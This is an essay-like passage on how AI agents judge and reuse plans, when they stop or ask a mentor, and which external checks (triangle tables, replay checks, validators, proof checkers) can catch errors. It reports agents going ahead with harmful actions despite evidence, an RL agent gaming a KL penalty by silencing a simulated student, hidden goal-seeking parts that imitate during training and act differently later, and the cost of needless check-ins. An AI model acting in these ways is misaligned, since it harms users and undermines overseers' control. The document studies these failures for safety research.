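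When an agent judges a plan it can't reliably evaluate, its rejection may be stronger evidence than its approval. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of correct steps and 86% of wrong ones, so its approval was only 1.1 times as likely for a correct step as for a wrong one, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. It rejected 14% of wrong steps and about 2% of correct ones, so rejection was about 8 times as likely for a wrong step. If this pattern holds for plans, an agent should take its objections to such a plan seriously and give little weight to having none.

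A proof is also unusually easy to check because the experts required a justification for everything it used. A procedure for restarting a checkout service doesn't have to meet that requirement, so it can depend on a condition it leaves unstated. A careful reader looking for wrong steps would not find that condition.

Results for facts differ from those for proofs. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight small and medium-sized models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. With enough training, this gap usually closed. It reopened when training moved on to other subjects, because the models lost the ability to produce the answer sooner than the ability to recognize it.

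The same pattern appeared in larger models on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score only half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. The gap between recalling an answer and judging a proposed one was small for well-documented facts, and for lottery numbers the model often could do neither.

Davidson and colleagues also mention exceptions to the usual finding that models judge work better than they produce it. Song and colleagues found no such gap on one set of factual questions, possibly because the model had already learned the answers thoroughly. West and colleagues documented the reverse on some tasks, where models produced good work that they couldn't judge well. Davidson and colleagues think those tasks test something other than factual memory, but don't explain why the gap reverses.

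Their experiment with changed facts matters most for borrowed plans. After the researchers replaced an answer in the training data with a new one, the models gave the new answer to an open question. But when shown either the old answer or the new one, they confirmed it. The training data did not mark the old answer as false, and real updates seldom do either. Frontier models showed a milder form of this problem with music charts, where they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random hit.

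An agent reading an outdated wiki page could make the same mistake. It might name the right server if asked, yet confirm the old one after seeing it in the instructions. Judging an answer would then be harder than producing one, and the agent would do better to write down what it expects before opening the page. This would help with individual facts in a plan, but not with a whole plan that the agent couldn't have produced. None of these studies tested the approach on procedures.

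### From knowing to stopping

An accurate judgment helps only if the agent acts on it. In the tests with faulty tools, models sometimes worked out the right answer but still reported the tool's wrong one.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, measured whether agents stop when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with tools for jobs such as booking travel and sending money. In each pair, one task was sound and the other differed in a single detail that made it wrong to go ahead, such as missing information, a contradiction between two records, or a broken tool. An agent passed the second kind only if it withheld the harmful action and explicitly refused or asked for clarification. It got credit for a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that chose at random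 could expect at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks and stopped correctly on 59.1% of the others. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at stopping than at acting.

Being good at tasks didn't make a model good at stopping. Most models were slightly less likely to stop on the other task in a pair when they had solved the sound one. Newer Claude and Gemini models had improved mainly by stopping more reliably, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had got better at acting but worse at stopping.

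The kind of problem mattered more than when it appeared. Agents got 67% of pairs right when they lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% when two sources of evidence conflicted. This is discouraging because an agent would normally discover that a plan is outdated through such a conflict, between the page's description and the live system's output.

When problems came to light only during the work, 74% of failures to stop happened after the agent had already received the evidence in a tool's output. In one case, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and then wrote up the protected content anyway. In another, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Agents were no more likely to hold back when a task would change something than when it was only a request for information.

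Liu and colleagues counted stopping without explanation as a failure, and agents did this in 17.8% of the runs where stopping was right. That seems harsh, because an unexplained halt usually does less damage than a wrong action. Their tasks also contain faults that should stop any competent agent, so the study tests whether an agent recognizes a bad task. A bad task is easier to define than one beyond a particular agent's ability. An agent that misses faults in a task can hardly be trusted to recognize when a task is beyond its ability.

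In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) separated judgment from action more directly. They gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. Some required outside tools, some required them for only part of the work, and some required none. Each model first stated which tools a task needed without attempting it, then did the task freely in a separate run. The table covers the 398 tasks that needed no tools. Its last two columns are calculated from the published results.

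| Model | Judged correctly that no tool was needed | Used no tool after a correct judgment | Used no tool after a wrong judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 6% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 39% | 42% |

What these models said about needing a tool gave almost no indication of whether they would use one. If they had acted on their judgments, the third column would be much higher than the fourth, but it is about the same or lower. (GPT-5 misjudged only 23 tasks, so its last figure is rough.) Some other models did show a connection. GPT-4.1, for example, used no tool in 72% of cases after a correct judgment and 45% after a wrong one.

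An unnecessary tool call is a minor fault and sometimes a sensible precaution, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would go ahead with something dangerous. But they contrast with the job-offer experiment, in which decisions closely followed stated confidence. The most likely reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked for the estimate and the decision in the same reply, while Li and colleagues asked for the judgment in one run and observed the behavior in another. An agent that had to state its judgment just before each irreversible step might therefore follow it more often, though none of these studies tested that.

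## Restricting agents to familiar ground and having them ask for help

Some mistakes are catastrophic because nobody can undo them, such as crashing a car or deleting the only copy of a file. An agent that takes a 0.1% risk of such a mistake at every step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding one for 1,000 steps, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to cut the risk to about 0.001% per step. An agent can't safely learn to avoid these mistakes by making them, and agents often fail to stop even when a task is plainly faulty. Some researchers therefore want agents to act alone only in familiar situations and otherwise to ask a mentor, a trusted person or system that can tell them what to do.

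### When asking now and then is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this can succeed. In their model, the agent meets a new situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor for help. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these chances, which is its chance of getting through the whole task without catastrophe. It never sees the chances themselves, just as a driver learns whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

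As tasks get longer, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe throughout the task should shrink to zero, and so should the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. The first requirement is stricter than the usual one in learning theory, which counts an agent as successful if its average loss per step falls to zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does very well by the usual standard, but if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.004%.

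An agent can learn from past answers only if it can apply them to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance d apart, carrying the mentor's action over from one to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number.

Even so, an agent can't in general achieve both aims. For any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, there are tasks that the mentor is certain to survive but the agent is almost certain not to.

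In the proof, situations are points on a line divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an agent can't work out which is safe in one section from knowing the answer in another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action never carries a risk above 0.005%. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of them, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

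With 10,000 questions, the agent could explore every section, but in the theorem, the number of sections is chosen based on how often the agent asks. The sections can't be too narrow, though, because with a million of them, the wrong action is so nearly safe that an agent that always chose it would survive at least 61% of the time. The danger is greatest when there are many more sections than questions but many fewer sections than steps.

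### Acting close to earlier answers

Real mentors are seldom this arbitrary. An agent can usually learn something about one server from an engineer's answer about another. Plaut and colleagues' positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known set of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One such set is all rules with a single cutoff, such as "restart the service if more than a certain share of requests fail", provided the situations aren't too concentrated around a few values. The set in the negative result doesn't meet this condition because its policies can follow any pattern.

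When the condition holds, an agent can achieve both aims like this:

1. It keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. It sometimes asks at random and lowers the weight of policies that predicted the answer wrongly.
2. In a new situation, it picks a policy from the list, favoring those with more weight, and notes the action that policy recommends.
3. It looks for an earlier answer in which the mentor chose the same action in a situation close to this one.
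4. If it finds one, it acts. Otherwise, it asks, does what the mentor would do, and records the answer.

The weights limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and when it does differ, the search for a close case limits the harm. The agent can mispredict the mentor and still be fairly safe because the mentor recently found the same action safe in a similar situation.

Familiarity here depends on the action as well as the place. Suppose a self-driving car has often observed its mentor staying behind a lorry on wet bends, and its chosen policy now recommends overtaking a lorry on a wet bend. The car has no record of the mentor overtaking on a similar bend, so it asks for help even though wet bends are familiar.

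The first model only requires the agent to survive, and it evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same series of situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to tasks where each action affects what comes next, nobody resets the agent, and the agent also has to do useful work. In one example, the agent must choose between an action that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever, with no way to tell in advance which is which. Some earlier measures would count an agent that chose badly as a success, because all its later actions are equally good. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

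The agent's average reward can provably approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero. An agent that always acts almost as safely as its mentor ends up in almost the same places, so it earns almost the same reward.

The number of questions can still be very large. The bound grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. The agent needs an earlier case close to each new one, and this takes many more cases as dimensions are added. Having one within about a tenth of the range takes around 10 cases in one dimension and around 10 billion in ten. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest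 that starting from recorded data would greatly reduce the number of questions.

### What counts as similar

Two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, probably carry about the same risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that measures similarity by size will treat a dangerous spot like a harmless one. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the spots would put them far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to measure the distance to the nearest earlier case, not the full description. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but whoever designs that measure must already know where the risk jumps.

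Agents that retrieve plans by comparing task descriptions have the same weakness. In the invented checkout case, if the agent's description leaves out the pricing service, today's request exactly matches requests that a mentor approved before the system changed, so the agent clears the data without asking.

The theorem assumes that the agent measures distance perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. Without the assumption about similar situations, an agent also can't reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple set.

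### What a question costs

The guarantees are only as good as the mentor. If a mentor takes a 0.1% risk per step, an agent that matches it perfectly has the same 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use an agent for the job.

Their mentor also answers at once and follows the same policy however many questions arrive. Real mentors may be slow, and a person who has approved the last 200 requests may approve the next one without reading it. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Asking is worthwhile if

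risk of a mistake × share of mistakes the mentor would catch × loss from a mistake > cost of asking.

Suppose an irreversible mistake would cost 10,000 minutes of work, and the only cost of asking is the time spent waiting.

| Mentor | Share of mistakes caught | Wait | Asking pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and attentive | 50% | 5 minutes | 0.1% |
| Prompt, but approves from habit | 5% | 5 minutes | 1% |
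| Attentive, but away until tomorrow | 50% | 8 hours | 9.6% |

An agent with a slow or inattentive mentor should therefore act alone more often, although it then gets less protection. Needless questions can also make the mentor in the first row behave like the one in the second. The situation in the third row is much better if the agent can do other work while it waits.

None of this helps when the mentor is wrong for the same reason as the agent. An engineer who also learned the checkout procedure from the old wiki page would readily confirm it in good faith.

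### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers can also restrict an agent without having a mentor available. When they train a language model on reward, they often penalize it for departing from what a base policy would do. The base policy is usually a model trained only to predict text that people wrote. The reward never quite captures what the developers want, and the penalty is supposed to stop the agent from exploiting the difference.

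Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this rule can fail because the base policy is a prediction of what trusted people would do, and predictions are uncertain. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that favored failure in the block-stacking example. An agent that always takes an action the base policy gives a 1 in 22,000 probability incurs a penalty of ln 22,000, or about 10. The penalty is infinite for any action the base policy rules out completely.

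A careful predictor rules out very little in a new situation. Suppose it has years of records of an engineer at work, but none from a day when the whole network was down. The records leave open many things the engineer might do that day, so the predictor has to give each some probability, including things the engineer would never actually do. It should give more probability to simple behavior, such as "do nothing from now on", than to complicated behavior, because simple explanations are more often right.

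An agent trained on reward can look for whichever of these possibilities gets the most reward. It incurs a large penalty once, when it switches to the new behavior. After that the penalty is small, because the predictor takes the new behavior into account and predicts that it will continue.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized predictor that considers every possible program. They show that after something unprecedented happens, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while keeping its total penalty below a limit. That limit depends mainly on how short a description of the reward and the unprecedented event can be. It doesn't depend on how safely the trusted people behaved or how long the agent acts. More data helps only indirectly, by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and this makes the rule safer extremely slowly.

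No computer can run the ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested the mechanism on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher, the base model played a student, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. The agent's total penalty for the conversation could not exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

With an allowance of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program counted each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum. The agent used most of its allowance in the first few turns, and after that, staying silent added little to the penalty. Another language model compared these conversations with the base model's and rated the base model's better 89% of the time. With an allowance of 10, the agent couldn't guarantee silence, but most of its penalty still came from making silence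 more likely. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, so a small average penalty per word gives little assurance that the agent will behave well.

A teacher who stays silent is rude but harmless, and the experiment doesn't confirm the whole argument, since silence is a simple policy whether or not it earns the most reward. But the experiment supports the central step. Cohen and colleagues think that far fewer than 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base model but moved further than that from the people the model was supposed to represent.

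### Asking when predictions disagree

Their replacement is "don't do anything I mightn't do". It uses an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which keeps many models of the person it copies and uses those that best fit the record. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to act instead.

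Suppose two models fit an engineer's record equally well. In this situation, the first predicts that the engineer will always restart the service without clearing the data, while the second gives a 2% chance that the engineer will clear it. An ordinary predictor averages the two and gets 1%, so clearing the data uses ln 100, or about 4.6, which is within an allowance of 10. The cautious imitator gives clearing the data a probability of zero, so no allowance is large enough to permit it. The imitator restarts the service directly 98% of the time and asks for help the other 2%.

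This works because the lowest estimate can't exceed the true value as long as the imitator includes an accurate model. An agent that stays within a certain distance of the cautious imitator then also stays within that distance of the real person. Developers can make it as unlikely as they wish that the accurate model is left out by having the imitator include enough models.

The imitating agent also asks for help less over time. In a small simulation from the 2021 paper, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, who quit if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the travel agent. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps and roughly 12,300 recommendations. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit.

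Like the ideal predictor, the full method requires far too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test in 2024. A natural shortcut is to train several models and have the agent ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every plausible view of the person. Models trained on the same records may all miss the same thing. In the checkout case, they could all predict that the engineer clears the data, because the engineer always has, and then the agent wouldn't ask for help.

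Caution also limits what an agent can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect their rule to let an agent perform somewhat better than a human, but not as well as a machine could. A reader of the summary that Cohen, Hutter and colleagues posted on LessWrong objected that people would happily reward an AI system for winning a game of chess or curing malaria, even if some of its steps were ones they would never have taken. The rule blocks those steps along with the dangerous ones, or at least makes the agent ask the mentor, who may not be able to judge them.

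### Whether copying people is already safe

An AI system that only imitates humans, with no reward to maximize, may not need an extra restriction against the very worst outcomes. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that anyone who did would very probably not let everyone die. An AI system that took total control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator toward behavior that nobody can tell from a human's, so a highly capable imitator should be very unlikely to do this.

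Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter answer involve some part of the imitator that pursues goals more ruthlessly than a person would. One objection is that a good imitator must be able to plan, because people do, and the best plan for almost any goal might begin with taking control. They reply that predicting people requires human planning, which is limited and a bit lazy. An imitator capable of taking over the world should also be able to learn that people don't plan that way.

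Another objection is that a hidden part with its own goals might copy people faithfully during training to avoid being changed, then act differently in use. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019, mainly for agents that learn from reward. Cohen and Hutter argue that in an imitator, the hidden part would only approve the output of the part that does the copying during training. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the hidden part. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

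Their case doesn't conflict with the argument about the silent teacher, where a predictor of humans leaves room for very inhuman behavior, because the agents use the predictor differently. Sampling actions directly from it rarely produces inhuman ones, while an agent trained on reward searches for them. Cohen and Hutter therefore exclude agents trained on reward and want regulators to treat long-term planners much more strictly than imitators. But developers of leading language models usually add training on reward, so their case doesn't cover most of the agents in use.

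It also assumes that the agent imitates well, which is doubtful when the agent lacks the abilities of the person it copies. And it concerns only human extinction, not smaller mistakes. A faithful copy of the Amazon engineer would still have followed the outdated advice.

### Written limits of competence

People restrict one another and their machines to familiar ground by writing down what each may do, without measuring distances. The engineering body SAE International uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. A developer might specify mapped streets in one city, in daylight and without snow. A vehicle about to leave those conditions has to hand control to a person or, if it's designed to drive without one, stop safely.

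Such limits are easy to apply because sensors can check most of them and the developer decides beforehand what counts as familiar. But they cover only the conditions that somebody thought to list. Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous amounts of data. A car can usually park and wait safely for help, but an agent that stops halfway through changing a live database may do more damage than if it had finished or never started.

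Professional codes leave more to judgment. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States requires engineers to work only in areas of their competence. The American Psychological Association has a similar rule, but allows psychologists to go beyond their training in an emergency when no other help is available, until the emergency ends or suitable help arrives. The exception allows for the harm that refusing to help can do. Examinations, supervised practice and the threat of discipline support both codes, so the public doesn't depend entirely on practitioners' judgments of their own competence.

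AI developers' rules resemble the professional codes more than the vehicle limits. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, lists knowing the limits of one's expertise as a standard of good professional work. The January 2026 version also says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. But it warns against needless caution too, and a passage quoted in *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* criticizes checking in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks". The table of mentors shows the same trade-off with numbers.

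OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The Spec also tells models to be truthful about their uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on human oversight, under which models should make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. If somebody notices that an agent has gone wrong, these rules help people stop it.

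Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version much like the old one in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Hard cases matter for competence because they are where an agent seems to know what it is doing. Both companies also admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

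A rule based on the type of action depends less on the agent's ability to judge what it understands. An agent required to get confirmation before deleting anything on a live system would ask in the checkout case, no matter how familiar the procedure looked. It would also ask about many safe deletions, and the person answering would still need to know about the pricing service.

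## Checks that can replace the agent's own judgment

A mentor who knows no more about the pricing service than the agent does will approve the same bad plan. A check that works even if nobody involved understands the plan might be a better safeguard. The check can be a list, supplied with the plan, of what must be true for each step to work, or a separate program that examines the plan or its result.

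### Plans that carry their own conditions

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes software for a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. One program, STRIPS, made the plans, and another, PLANEX, carried them out. STRIPS attached conditions to each plan by storing it as a triangle table, which lists what each step needs and where each of those things comes from.

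Suppose the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. It plans to go through the door, then push the box back through it. Slightly simplified, the table looks like this:

| | True beforehand | Supplied by step 1 | Supplied by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (go to room 2) needs | Robot in room 1; door joins the rooms | | |
| Step 2 (push the box to room 1) needs | Box in room 2; door joins the rooms | Robot in room 2 | |
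| The goal needs | The object is a box | | Box in room 1 |

PLANEX tests whether the robot can start from a particular step by reading that step's row and the rows below it, skipping anything that this step or a later one will supply. Everything else in those rows must already be true. To start from step 2, for example, the robot and the box must both be in room 2, the door must join the rooms, and the object must be a box.

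PLANEX works upward from the bottom of the table. If the goal's conditions are already true, it stops. Otherwise, it finds the latest step from which the rest of the plan would work, carries out that step, and tests the table again. If no step qualifies, STRIPS makes a new plan.

Under this rule, the robot does nothing if somebody has already moved the box to room 1. If its push fails and the box is still in room 2, it pushes again. If somebody has taken the box to room 3, which has no door to room 1, the robot needs a new plan. It gets all three cases right without working out why the plan was a good one. But the rule never makes the robot give up on a push that fails every time. PLANEX also tests the conditions against the robot's stored description of its surroundings, which may be wrong.

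A table can also lack a condition. STRIPS replaces the names in a plan with variables so it can reuse the plan with other boxes and rooms. In an example from Fikes and colleagues, a plan pushes two boxes to two different places. If STRIPS reused this plan with the same box in both roles, the table would put that box in two places at once. The original plan didn't need to state that the boxes were different, because it was made for two specific boxes. The researchers had the program add such conditions, which it could do because every action came with a list of the facts it makes false.

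In the invented checkout case, a program could have added the missing condition only if somebody had recorded that the pricing service used the temporary data. But if the plan had included the condition "no other service uses this data", an agent could have looked up which services used it and stopped, even without knowing what would go wrong.

The idea has lasted. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) proposed basing a robot programming language on it. A blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes 2026 research that used two of the paper's methods, replacing names with variables and working backward from the goal, to learn planning policies. The post reports that these policies beat the state of the art.

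### Plans that carry their reasons

A triangle table records what a step needs but not why the planner chose that step over another. Carbonell (1983) proposed storing the reason for each decision and the facts it depended on. The record would also include rejected alternatives, dead ends and why they failed, and unstated assumptions, such as another person's cooperation.

When a new problem starts out like an old one, the planner goes through the old decisions in order and keeps each one whose reasons still hold. If a reason no longer holds, the planner can look for another justification, try to make the missing fact true, or return to the rejected alternatives. If most of the old decisions no longer make sense, the planner abandons the old plan. Carbonell left the exact cutoff to be set by experiment.

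His example is a programmer who has written quicksort, a sorting method, in the language Pascal and now needs it in Lisp. Translating line by line would produce a poor Lisp program. The programmer can still split the list and sort each part separately, but would need to reconsider storing the items in an array because Lisp handles lists so well.

Recording the reasons for a plan would help an agent compare it with alternatives. Suppose someone had noted on the wiki page that engineers cleared the data only because an old version of the checkout service crashed otherwise. An agent that saw a newer version running would have had reason to consider restarting the service without clearing the data.

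*Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY* (Veloso and Carbonell, 1993) describes a system that records the reasons behind its past decisions and checks whether they still apply before reusing them. In the simplest test, a rocket must carry several objects from A to B but can't fly back. A planner that deals with one object at a time flies the first object to B and strands the rest. When the system solves the problem for two objects, it records that flying before loading both failed because no action returns the rocket to A. Given four objects, it finds that this reason still applies and loads all of them before flying.

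Planning for four objects took 117.5 seconds from scratch and 7.75 seconds with the two-object case as a guide. Including the 4.5 seconds needed to solve the two-object case, reuse was still almost ten times as fast. The gains were smaller in two more complicated settings, where reuse cut the search by factors of 1.5 and 2.

These factors rose to 2 and 2.6 when the system chose old cases by comparing only the facts that had helped achieve the goal. For example, the key to a locked door counts only if the old plan went through that door. This tests fit better than comparing whole task descriptions, as many agents' memory systems do, but it can't account for facts that nobody recorded.

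### Why repairing a plan is harder than checking it

Checking a plan against a list of conditions takes one pass through the plan, but repairing a plan that fails can be much harder. Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that, in the worst case, adapting an old plan is no easier than planning from scratch, even if the old and new goals differ by a single condition.

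A fast method for adapting any plan to a goal with one extra condition would also give us a fast method for planning from scratch. A planner could start with an empty plan for a goal with no conditions, then add the real conditions one at a time, adapting the plan each time. If no plan existed at some stage, none would exist for the full goal either. Computer scientists doubt that a fast method for planning from scratch exists for planning problems in general.

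Requiring a planner to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make the job even harder. For some kinds of problem, a planner can find a new plan quickly, but deciding whether any plan keeps a given number of the old steps is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Choosing which old plan to adapt is hard too, because the planner must decide which old object corresponds to which new one. With eight blocks in each problem, there are 40,320 ways to pair them. Nebel and Koehler tested a system that tried every pairing, and in one case the matching took longer than adapting the plan.

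In *On the Complexity of Plan Adaptation by Derivational Analogy*, Au, Muñoz-Avila and Nau argue that this result, sometimes cited as proof that reuse is harder than planning afresh, assumes the planner must keep as many old steps as it can. A planner that replays the reasons behind an old plan can drop the plan as soon as a decision doesn't fit. They show that such a planner never has to search a larger space of plans than it would without the old plan, and that the space can be exponentially smaller. This comparison leaves out the time spent finding the old plan, but it explains how Veloso and Carbonell could get such large savings without contradicting the theorem.

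*Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (De Haan, Roubickova and Szeider, 2013) identifies a case where reuse is provably manageable. The old plan stays whole, and extra steps can be added only before and after it. Limiting the number of extra steps doesn't help enough, because 1,000 possible actions already allow a billion sequences of three.

Drawing the extra steps from a small set of actions helps, however many steps there are. In a model where each action sets certain facts to fixed values, the result depends only on the order in which each action last took effect. Five permitted actions can then lead to at most 326 different situations from any given starting point. An agent with a short list of approved repairs is in a similar position, but an agent that may try anything has no such limit.

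### Recording and replaying work

Language-model agents can also reuse plans that come with checks. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentRR, a system that records a person or a capable model doing a task, summarizes the recording, and has an agent replay it on similar tasks.

The summary comes in versions with different amounts of detail. A low-level version is a script of clicks or commands, with blanks for details that change, such as a name or date. It is fast and predictable, but a new page layout can break it. A high-level version describes the procedure in words, and a model works out the actions. AgentRR is designed to use the most detailed version likely to succeed. It defaults to the script if the application hasn't changed, and falls back on the description, which requires a more capable model, when the script doesn't fit.

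Separate check functions limit what the agent can do during replay. They can:

- block a payment that the user hasn't confirmed
- require earlier fields in a form to be complete before the agent fills in later ones
- compare the values it enters with the user's request
- verify that it repeats an action the right number of times

A person or a model can write these checks. Feng and colleagues want them to be much smaller than the agent's model, so that people can inspect them. A user who trusts the checks doesn't have to trust the agent's reasoning as much.

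In the case study, a user recorded two ways of filling in an online form. During replay, a check stopped the agent from entering the date after the gate, an order that the form allowed but neither recording had used. Such a rule prevents some mistakes, but it also blocks harmless variations and would allow an outdated procedure that matched the recordings. Feng and colleagues say that an OpenAI agent worked on the form for about three minutes without completing it. They give no success rate for AgentRR, so the example shows how the system works but not how reliable it is.

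### Tests, validators and proof checkers

Other checks don't depend on where a plan came from. Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They can reveal a mistake even when nobody understands the code, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests didn't include.

A plan validator checks a plan without carrying it out. It starts from a description of the current situation, checks that the conditions for the first action are met, updates the description with the action's effects, and goes on to the next action. At the end, it checks whether the goal has been met. One system in Nebel and Koehler's experiments tries to prove that an old plan solves a new problem. If the proof succeeds, the system reuses the plan unchanged. If it fails, the failed proof shows what to repair.

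A proof checker gives the strongest assurance. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to n variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent below some fixed fraction of n.

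According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation came with a proof that a computer had checked in Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code. Lean's core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Fortnow adds that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, but nobody had to wait for those before relying on the result. A reader needed to trust the core program and confirm that the formal statement, its definitions and its assumptions were the intended ones, regardless of how the AI system found the proof.

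Language models that grade mathematics tend to miss errors when they couldn't solve the problem themselves. The proof checker Lean doesn't have this weakness, because it applies the same simple rules to easy and hard proofs.

### What a passed check can miss

A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the definition of running time had counted any multiplication as one step, however long the numbers. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that a machine with this power could solve 3-SAT quickly, so a correct proof about it would not show anything about real computers. Anthropic posted a refutation of its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which makes this kind of mistake less likely.

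The statement can also be true without being what the user needs. A method that takes 2 to the power 100n/log₂n steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would be faster than trying every combination only for n larger than 2¹⁰⁰. The theorem would therefore not justify an agent's using such a method to speed up a scheduling program.

Tests miss the real goal more often, because they usually check only a sign of success. A test that checkout responds within two seconds could pass while every price is wrong. The risk grows when an agent writes its own tests, because the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both the work and the test, as it did for some of Han and colleagues' agents.

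Plan validators miss side effects that an action's description leaves out. In STRIPS and similar models, an action changes only the facts listed in its description. If the description of "clear the temporary data" doesn't mention pricing, the validator treats pricing as unaffected and approves the plan, even if clearing the data would change prices. Proof checkers don't have this problem, because writing down a proof step can't damage anything outside the proof.

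### Dry runs and reversible steps

An agent can look for missing conditions and side effects by doing a dry run of the plan in a simulation or a separate copy of the system, where mistakes do little harm. Feng and colleagues suggest letting an untrusted model explore a task in an isolated copy, then having a trusted agent replay only the approved actions on the real system.

A dry run reveals only problems that the copy can reproduce. If the copy contains the checkout service but not the pricing service, clearing the data will look safe. If it contains both, the fault will occur, but a person or a test still has to check the prices to detect it.

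A reversible step acts on the real system, so nobody has to build an accurate copy. The agent could move the temporary data to another folder instead of deleting it. Pricing would still fail, but moving the data back could restore pricing within minutes. But the agent would need an alarm on pricing as well as checkout, and customers might already have paid the wrong amount by the time the data is moved back.

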